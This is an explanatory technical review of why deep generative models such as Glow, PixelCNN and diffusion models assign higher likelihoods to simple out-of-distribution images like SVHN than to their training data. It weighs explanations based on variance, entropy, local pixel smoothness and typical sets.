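# Out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models: assumptions about images and their transfer to other data

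## How generative models are used to spot unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a machine learning system comes from a different distribution than the system's training data. Such inputs are called OOD, and inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution. Most machine learning methods assume that a system in use will receive only in-distribution inputs, and an ordinary classifier gives no signal when this assumption is false. A network trained to sort photographs into ten categories will put an eleventh kind of object into one of the ten, often with high confidence. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of why this matters. A diagnostic system without OOD detection will misjudge a disease that was not in its training data, and driving software should hand control to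 a human when the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

Anomaly detection and novelty detection are closely related to OOD detection. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) distinguish the fields by how much information a method has about its training data, but acknowledge that researchers use the names interchangeably. Many OOD detectors rely on the training data's category labels, but those that use generative models usually don't. They also need no examples of OOD inputs, which is their main advantage because nobody can collect in advance a representative sample of everything that might go wrong.

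### A density and a threshold

The classic proposal comes from Christopher Bishop, whose *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) dealt with a practical obstacle. Industrial users hesitated to adopt neural networks because it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would go on producing reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop named novel inputs as an important source of errors, studied how the reliability of a network's outputs varies with the novelty of its inputs, and tried out a numerical measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The recipe is to fit a probability density $p(x)$ to the training inputs and then to distrust the network's output wherever $p(x)$ is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, write the rule as a division of all possible inputs into two sets,

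$$\mathcal{X}_{in} = \{x : p(x) > \lambda\}, \qquad \mathcal{X}_{out} = \{x : p(x) \le \lambda\},$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ is such that $\mathcal{X}_{in}$ contains a fixed share of the probability, for example 95%.

In practice, one sets the threshold $\lambda$ by computing $p(x)$ for a batch of held-out in-distribution examples and taking the fifth percentile. The detector then falsely flags about one in twenty ordinary inputs. One cannot tell from the training data how many OOD inputs it will catch. Since the rule depends only on the order of the scores, any increasing function of the density gives the same decisions, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, and almost everyone uses the logarithm.

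In the same year as Bishop, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) took a similar approach in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to "normal" states of a system and used a threshold on this mixture to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

Using a density threshold to define what is abnormal involves a choice because, as Le Lan and Dinh stress, infinitely many sets contain 95% of a distribution. For a standard Gaussian, one such set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and another is the whole line except for a band about 0.13 wide around zero. A density threshold selects the interval and treats the tails as abnormal, which matches what most people mean by unusual in one dimension. Whether it also matches what they mean for a picture with three thousand colour values is an empirical question.

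### The models that supply the density

For a long time that question was hard even to pose, because nobody could fit a good density to data with so many dimensions. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that represent a probability distribution, removed the obstacle. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average log-likelihood of the training examples. The likelihood of an input here means the probability, or the probability density, that the trained model assigns to it. Maximising it amounts to shrinking the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true distribution $p^*$ and the model:

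$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_n) - \mathbb{H}(p^*).$$

The last term, the entropy of the true distribution, does not depend on the model. Total probability is always one, so a model that assigns more probability to the training data must assign less elsewhere. This is the intuition for expecting OOD inputs to score low.

An **autoregressive model** predicts each value of an input from the values before it and multiplies the probabilities:

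$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

PixelCNN, a well-known generative model for images, processes a picture's colour values in a fixed order and predicts a distribution over the 256 possible intensities of each value, given the earlier ones. Multiplying the probabilities assigned to the actual values gives the exact probability of the picture under the model.

A **normalizing flow** maps inputs invertibly to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. If $f$ is the map and $p_Z$ the simple density, the change-of-variables formula gives

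$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The second term accounts for stretching. If $f$ doubles all small distances around a one-dimensional $x$, the density at $x$ is twice the density at $f(x)$. Designers build $f$ from steps whose determinant is easy to compute. A common one, the coupling layer, leaves half of the values unchanged and feeds them to a network whose outputs scale and shift the other half. This step is easy to undo, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors. Glow, the flow discussed most below, stacks many such layers. Flows of this kind also give an exact likelihood.

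There is a continuous version as well, in which a network supplies a velocity field and a differential equation carries each point from noise to data. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give its log-likelihood as

$$\log p_1(x(1)) = \log p_0(x(0)) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\, J(t)\, dt,$$

where $p_0$ is the Gaussian noise density, $p_1$ the model's density over data and $J(t)$ the matrix of derivatives of the velocity field along the path. The formula is exact, but the integral needs a numerical solver and in practice a few random vectors stand in for the full trace.

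A **variational autoencoder** (VAE) generates an input $x$ in two stages: it draws a short hidden code $z$ and decodes it. The likelihood is then an integral over every code that might have produced $x$, and for a neural decoder nobody can compute that integral exactly. Training instead maximises a lower bound,

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)),$$

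in which $q$ is a second network that guesses the code from the input. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, showed that heavier sampling methods can estimate the likelihood itself, but most OOD work uses the bound. Generative adversarial networks, another family with a decoder, offer no tractable likelihood at all, and for that reason they play little part here.

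A **diffusion model** learns to remove noise. Training mixes an input $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at many strengths, $x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon$, and trains a network to recover $x$ or $\epsilon$ with the smallest squared error. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Researchers estimate the likelihood either with a lower bound, as in a VAE, or by numerically solving a differential equation, as in a continuous flow.

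### Bits per dimension and AUROC

Log-likelihoods of images are large negative numbers that grow with the size of the image, so the literature reports bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of input values $D$:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

A lower score in bits per dimension means that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression, and *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) interprets it as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits, so a model that reaches 3.5 has found a good deal of regularity in the images.

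Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but a flow models a continuous density, which can rise without limit at those numbers and give the model an arbitrarily good score. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe the usual remedy, which is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. They prove that the average log-density on the noisy data then cannot exceed the log-probability of a corresponding model on the original whole numbers. This makes the scores of flows and autoregressive models comparable.

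Bits per dimension describe a whole dataset on average, but detection depends on how much the scores of individual in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector ranks a random in-distribution input as more normal than a random OOD input. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more normal. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it does not show how well a deployed detector with a fixed threshold would perform.

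Four image datasets recur throughout the literature. They form two pairs, and the images within each pair have the same dimensions, so a model trained on one dataset can score images from the other without modification.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 |
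| CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| SVHN | house numbers from street photographs, colour | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |

By the custom of the field, "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN" names the training data first and the OOD data second.

### The 2018 result

By 2018, everything Bishop's method required was available. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at DeepMind tried it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), training Glow on one dataset and scoring the test images of another. Glow assigned unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones, the opposite of what the team expected.

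| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

This is likelihood inversion, in which a model gives OOD inputs higher likelihood than in-distribution inputs. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of an image. A compressor built on this model would need about 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 image and 7,340 for an average SVHN image. The likelihood of the average SVHN image is therefore higher by a factor of about $2^{3300}$. For Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the gap is about 880 bits per image.

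The measurements suggest that poor training does not explain why the model assigned higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. The Glow model was smaller than the published one, to fit on a single graphics processor, yet its 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 came close to the full version's 3.35. Overfitting was slight, with training images at 3.386 bits per dimension, only 0.08 better than test images. Outliers did not distort the averages either, since histograms showed the whole distribution of SVHN images shifted towards higher likelihood. In comparisons made during training, CIFAR-10 never had the higher likelihood, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

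PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same inversion on both pairs of datasets, so it was not specific to Glow. It appeared even though PixelCNN computes likelihood exactly, as a product of probabilities, and the VAE gives only a bound. It also appeared with other training data. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the faces. A model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, assigned drastically higher likelihoods to SVHN, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10, than to ImageNet images.

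The score did catch some foreign inputs. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of random noise needed 15.773 bits per dimension, far more than any photograph, but a uniformly grey image needed only 0.589. The inversion disappeared when Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the datasets. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, and Glow trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST lower likelihoods than digits, as Bishop's rule requires. SVHN-trained Glow scored its own test images at 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model, which had no house numbers in its training data, scored them at 2.389, only a third of a bit per dimension worse, so house numbers are evidently easy for almost any competent image model to predict.

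The failure is severe when measured by AUROC. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports 0.095 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with the raw likelihood of an autoregressive model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.0256 with a flow model called ResFlow, and 0.9967 for the reverse pairing. The two ResFlow results rule out the simplest fix, which is to flag high likelihoods instead of low ones. That would raise the first ResFlow figure to 0.97 but lower the second to 0.003, and a user who does not know what kind of OOD input to expect cannot tell which direction to choose.

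Not every pair inverts in every experiment. In Kim and Yoon's tests Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST came out at 0.8797, a respectable score for a pair that had failed clearly in 2018. They used another flow and enlarged the greyscale images to 32 × 32 pixels with three identical colour channels, and either change might account for the difference. Results for diffusion models are more scattered still:

- Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, found the familiar inversion on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with the lower bound as the score.
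- Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found it on both classic pairs with a numerical solver. Taking more solver steps did not remove it, so they ruled out inaccurate likelihoods as the cause.
- Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, reported that the lower bound failed on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST but reached a surprising 0.941 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.
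- Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, list 0.545 for diffusion likelihood on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and an average of 0.584 over twelve pairs, which is little better than guessing.

The choice of bound, network and noise levels evidently matters a good deal for this family. The diffusion results do not provide a likelihood that can be trusted on a new dataset without checking. Inversion also occurs outside images. Cao and colleagues found it in a continuous flow for speech synthesis when they tried to detect mispronounced sounds.

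Researchers have since proposed many repairs, most of which keep the generative model and change the score. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists, among others, likelihood ratios between two models, corrections for the complexity of the input, and tests of whether a likelihood is typical instead of high. Many of these were developed and tested on the image pairs above, where inversion is linked to how simple the OOD images are. Several also rely directly on properties of images by cancelling background pixels, measuring simplicity with an image compressor such as PNG, or using the resemblance between neighbouring pixels. A row of laboratory values has no background pixels, and its columns have no natural neighbours, so it matters which repairs work because the inputs are images.

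## Why simple images receive high likelihoods

Images of house numbers and handwritten digits are simpler than photographs of animals or clothing. They have smoother surfaces, less texture and larger areas of a single colour. Nearly all researchers who study likelihood inversion connect it with this simplicity, but they disagree about how simplicity raises the likelihood and whether a perfect model would show the same inversion.

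### Smaller variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause in the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. Under their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the Gaussian density of the transformed image, as expected, but so much higher on the log-determinant that their total likelihood was higher. To test whether the log-determinant was the cause, they trained a constant-volume version of Glow, whose coupling layers shift values but never scale them. The log-determinant in this version is the same for every image, yet SVHN images still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

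The constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution, $q$ another distribution and $x_0$ a point near the middle of both. Expanding $\log p(x)$ to second order around $x_0$, and averaging over each distribution, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \nabla \log p(x_0)^T\big(\mathbb{E}_q[x] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

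where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices. The first term vanishes if the two datasets have the same mean. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN this is roughly true, since the means differ by less than 38 of the 256 intensity levels at every position. The second term multiplies the curvature of the log-density by the difference in variance. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher average.

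For constant-volume Glow with a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ as its simple distribution, and with covariances between different pixels left out, the expansion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right].$$

Each of the three numbers is CIFAR-10's variance minus SVHN's in one colour channel, summed over all 1,024 pixel positions. In the first channel, the sums are 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN, with intensities on a scale from 0 to 1. The factors $\alpha$ depend on the trained weights, but they are squared, so the result cannot be negative for any weights. This fits the earlier finding that neither stopping training sooner nor averaging five models removed the gap.

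Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. This idea also accounts for the ImageNet results. Of the collections they compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and the model trained on ImageNet gave SVHN the highest likelihoods. When the team reduced the variance by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

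The expansion is accurate only near $x_0$, and Nalisnick and colleagues call it a crude approximation. The final formula also ignores how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and an experiment by Kim and Yoon shows that this matters. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with an ordinary Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Detection was poor with very faint noise, but AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. If intensities run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about two and a half intensity levels. This noise adds only 0.0001 to a variance of roughly 0.05 per value, so the noisy SVHN images still varied less than CIFAR-10 images. Their likelihoods nevertheless fell below those of CIFAR-10, so pixel variance alone cannot explain the likelihoods. The noise also made each pixel much harder to predict from the rest of the picture.

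### Lower entropy

Entropy measures this kind of predictability. For discrete data, the entropy $\mathbb{H}(P)$ of a distribution $P$ is the average length of a sample under the best possible compression, in bits, or in nats if natural logarithms are used. Random noise is incompressible, so even faint noise considerably raises the entropy of a collection of smooth images.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain inversion with a short calculation. Let $P$ be the in-distribution data, $Q$ the OOD data, and $P_\theta$ the model with density $p_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that training shrinks equals the average negative log-likelihood minus the entropy of the data. Rearranged, this is

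$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] = -\mathbb{H}(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

The same relation holds for $Q$, and subtracting the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta) + \mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P).$$

A likelihood detector needs the left side to be positive. The first term on the right helps, because it is large when the model fits the OOD data badly. Training makes the second term small. The entropies do not depend on the model, so training cannot change them. For a perfect model, with $P_\theta = P$, the averages invert whenever

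$$\mathbb{H}(P) - \mathbb{H}(Q) > \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

Two Gaussians show that this can happen. Let $P = N(0, I)$ and $Q = N(0, 0.25\,I)$ in $d$ dimensions, so that $Q$ has half the standard deviation of $P$ in each dimension, and let the model be exactly $P$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is $0.318d$ nats, but the entropy of $Q$ is $0.693d$ nats lower than that of $P$, so the gap is $-0.375d$ nats. Because the density of $P$ falls with distance from the origin, AUROC is the probability that a random draw from $P$ lies closer to the origin than a random draw from $Q$.

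| Dimensions | Average log-likelihood of $P$ minus that of $Q$ (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.375 | 0.295 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −3.75 | 0.020 |

With ten dimensions, a detector that uses the exact density of $P$ ranks the pair wrongly 98% of the time. If the narrow Gaussian is the training distribution instead, AUROC rises to 0.98. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they swapped CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The variance and entropy accounts both give $0.375d$ in this example because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic, which makes the second-order expansion exact.

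The example also shows why the failure becomes more reliable with more dimensions. The average gap grows in proportion to $d$, while the random variation of the scores grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to go from averages to individual inputs. If $\mu$ is the average advantage of the OOD inputs and $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the difference between two random scores, AUROC is at most $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. For the two Gaussians this bound is about $3.8/d$, so at the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, AUROC would be at most about 0.001. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, also give high dimension, together with strongly correlated features, as a reason images are prone to inversion.

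Kim and Yoon used the identity to explain their experiment with noisy house numbers. If $Q'$ is the OOD distribution after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \ge \frac{d}{2}\log\!\left(e^{2\mathbb{H}(Q)/d} + 2\pi e \sigma^2\right) - \mathbb{H}(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

The right side rises with $\sigma$, fastest when the original entropy is low. Kim and Yoon argue that the noise does more than spoil the images, because replacing an image with a constant colour also spoils it, yet earlier work found that this can worsen the inversion.

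The size of the entropy difference is harder to determine for real images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem inferred the difference from the visible complexity of the datasets and left measurement to later work, because entropy is difficult to estimate in thousands of dimensions. The scores Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 allow a rough estimate. A model's average bits per dimension on the dataset it was trained on cannot be lower than that dataset's true entropy per dimension, so the score of a Glow model trained on each dataset can serve as an estimate of its entropy. These scores are 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN and 1.262 for MNIST.

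| Contribution to the gap (bits per dimension) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit to the OOD data, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P_\theta)$ | +0.332 | +0.571 |
| Entropy difference, $\mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P)$ | −1.407 | −1.696 |
| Total | −1.075 | −1.125 |

By this estimate, the entropy difference is three to four times as large as the term that should make the OOD images detectable. The calculation assumes that each Glow model fits its own dataset perfectly. None does, so the split between the two rows is approximate, but the totals are the measured gaps.

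### Smoothness in small neighbourhoods

The fit term in the table is surprisingly small, at a third of a bit per value for house numbers. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so they argue that it mostly learns how neighbouring pixels relate, whatever images it trains on. These relations are common to all natural images and make up most of the likelihood.

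Their simplest test used no neural network for the local score. For every pixel, they subtracted the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood from its value and used a 100-bin histogram to estimate how common each difference was. Summing the log-probabilities over an image gives a pseudo-likelihood, which is not a proper probability of the image and contains no information about objects. Across CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, its rank correlation with Glow's likelihoods was above 0.83, whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, general collection of small images.

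They then trained a small flow that cuts each image into sixteen patches of 8 × 8 pixels and scores every patch separately. Shuffling the patches would therefore not change the image's score. The small flow's likelihoods had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those of the full Glow.

A third test altered the images themselves, which makes it less likely that these correlations arose because local smoothness merely accompanied some other difference between images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and thus how much fine or coarse variation the image has, while the phases determine how the waves line up to form edges and shapes. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above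 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other image.

The training data had little effect on the ranking. Rank correlations between Glow models trained independently on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred categories), SVHN and Tiny Images were above 0.96. The correlation between models trained on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST was 0.85. A Glow trained on Tiny Images used 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, and one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 used 3.40. Training first on Tiny Images and then on CIFAR-10 reduced this to 3.36. Training on CIFAR-10 specifically therefore reduced the total by at most about 150 bits per image, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 experiment was 3,300 bits.

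Glow processes an image at three successive scales, and each contributes to the log-likelihood. The last scale carries most of the information about whole objects. Its contributions had an average correlation of 0.26 between models trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. The contributions of the earlier scales have a much wider range and dominate the sum. Holding the last scale's code fixed and adjusting the rest to raise the likelihood blurred the image until only its overall shape remained.

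Other simple measurements, including the number of background pixels and the size of the compressed file, also predict an image's likelihood. None of them depends much on what the image depicts.

### How coupling layers predict hidden pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the preference for smooth images to the working of a single coupling layer. They mainly studied RealNVP, a flow with the same kind of coupling layer as Glow. A mask separates the values that the layer leaves unchanged, the visible part $x_{id}$, from those that it shifts and scales, the masked part $x_{ch}$:

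$$y_{ch} = \big(x_{ch} + t(x_{id})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_{id})\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication value by value, and the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ depend only on the visible part. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the values of $s$, so training pushes $s$ upwards. But a large $s$ also magnifies the first bracket, and large outputs lie far from the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is low. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood only where $x_{ch} + t$ is close to zero, that is, where $-t$ accurately predicts the masked pixels.

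A calculation for one pixel value shows how much a smaller prediction error raises the log-likelihood. Suppose that the layer's output goes straight to the Gaussian and that the prediction error has size $e$. The pixel value then contributes $s - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\exp(2s)$ to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This contribution reaches its maximum, $-\ln e - \tfrac{1}{2}$, when $\exp(s) = 1/e$. Halving the error raises this maximum by $\ln 2$, or one bit. In this simplified picture, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension would mean that the CIFAR-10 model's prediction errors are about half as large for house numbers as for CIFAR-10 images.

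The standard masks make such accuracy on unfamiliar images easy to achieve. One is a checkerboard, which leaves visible pixels next to every masked pixel. In a smooth image, these neighbours predict the masked pixel well, whatever the image shows. The other mask hides some of several subsampled copies of the image, which also leaves neighbouring pixels visible. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the outputs of a small RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST and found that it predicted the masked pixels of handwritten digits well. The scale $s$ was largest over the background and over large patches of one colour.

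Flows can also predict pixels well by passing information about them between layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow with three coupling layers and horizontal masks, so that each layer had to transform one half of the picture using only the other half. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly. The second predicted the top half almost perfectly, even for digits, although the flow had trained only on clothing and half a digit does not determine the rest. They explain this by co-adaptation between layers. The first layer shifts the bottom half by an amount that depends on the top half, so the altered bottom half carries information about the top half. The second layer recovers that information and uses it to predict the top half, which the first layer had received as input. The third layer does the same for the bottom half. Like prediction from neighbouring pixels, this mechanism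 also works on images unlike the training data.

A flow still learns something about its training images. Kirichenko and colleagues took a flow trained on celebrity faces, encoded pictures from other datasets, replaced the codes for a 10 × 10 square in the middle with random ones and decoded the result. The flow put a face in the square, even in pictures of house numbers. What it learned about faces has little effect on the likelihood because that score is made up mostly of local predictions.

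If local prediction explains why simple images receive high likelihoods, a flow that gives adjacent pixels no special role should behave differently. Schirrmeister and colleagues built such a flow, a version of Glow with fully connected layers, in which every value can influence every other.

| Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
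| Convolutional | 2.9 | 15% |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 81% |

The fully connected version was a far worse model of clothing but a far better detector. Fully connected models trained on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST also no longer ranked images similarly, with a correlation of −0.2 instead of 0.85. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of locality, because the fully connected network also had fewer layers and some fixed random weights. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (Just and Ghosal, 2019) similarly reports that the inversion was less severe in two other flows that use fully connected networks, though it did not disappear under all conditions.

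PixelCNN has no coupling layers, so their details cannot explain the inversion in that model. But it predicts each value from earlier ones, including the pixels directly to the left and above, so it can also use the smoothness of an image to make better predictions.

### Would a perfect model invert?

Like the entropy account, the typical-set hypothesis implies that high likelihoods for house numbers could be correct. A distribution's typical set contains the samples whose log-likelihood is close to the average. In many dimensions, nearly all samples belong to it, but it need not include the points of highest density. For example, draws from a ten-dimensional standard Gaussian mostly lie about three units from the origin, although the density is greatest at the origin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019)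 suggests that, under a CIFAR-10 model, SVHN images lie outside the typical set in a region with high density but a negligible share of the total probability. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density. A detector based on typicality flags inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low.

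Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this view in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* and blame errors in the model. They argue that if SVHN images truly had high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, the images would lie in its support (the region where it has non-zero probability), and no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly.

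A second odd consequence of overlapping supports is that a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution. They drew 40,000 images from it, briefly trained a smaller Glow on them, and used celebrity faces as OOD inputs. The smaller Glow reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true distribution, although it fit the in-distribution images worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45. Neither consequence is a contradiction, and the two Gaussians also have overlapping supports.

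Zhang and colleagues also consider it arbitrary to treat the typical set as the normal region. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long series of tosses is all heads. Yet that series is not in the typical set, whose members have about three quarters heads. Replacing one typical series with the all-heads series gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. Small size and high probability therefore give no reason to prefer the typical set.

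Their explanation assumes that the in-distribution and OOD supports do not overlap. For example, nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model would give such an image zero probability, so if OOD images receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution images, the cause must be estimation error, which can be tiny. Suppose there are a million equally likely in-distribution images, each with probability $10^{-6}$, and 10,000 possible OOD images. A model that moves slightly more than 1% of its probability to the OOD images can give each of them a higher probability than any in-distribution image. Its average log-likelihood on in-distribution data falls only from about −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 OOD images, a shift of about 0.01% is enough, and the log-likelihood changes by about 0.0001. Such a model would almost never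 generate an OOD image and would perform very well on the usual measures.

Song, Song and Ermon (2019) made an earlier version of the misestimation argument in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*. They fit a single Gaussian to one-dimensional data that rarely fall near zero. The best fit has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest where the data are scarce. A single Gaussian is too simple to represent this distribution, whereas the model in Zhang and colleagues' example is nearly right.

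All sides can accept that complex images have much higher entropy than simple ones. The example with a million and 10,000 images depends on this difference, because a small error matters only if the OOD images occupy a much smaller region. The disagreement is about the size of the $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ term in the entropy identity when $P$ is the true distribution. By the rough estimate for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a model would need a divergence above about 1.4 bits per dimension to avoid inversion, and Glow reached 0.33. If the supports are disjoint, the true divergence is infinite and a perfect model would never invert. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this, and conclude from the finite scores of real models that poor fit may be part of the problem.

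Zhang and colleagues call the assumption of disjoint supports untestable because nobody has access to the true distributions. Just and Ghosal come closest to testing it. They showed that a linear boundary separates Fashion-MNIST from MNIST and that CIFAR-10 and SVHN are also trivial to separate. They take this as evidence that neither MNIST nor SVHN lies inside its more complex counterpart. A linear boundary can only separate two datasets whose means differ, so the equal-mean assumption of the variance account cannot hold exactly for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. However, separating the available samples does not prove that the underlying distributions never overlap.

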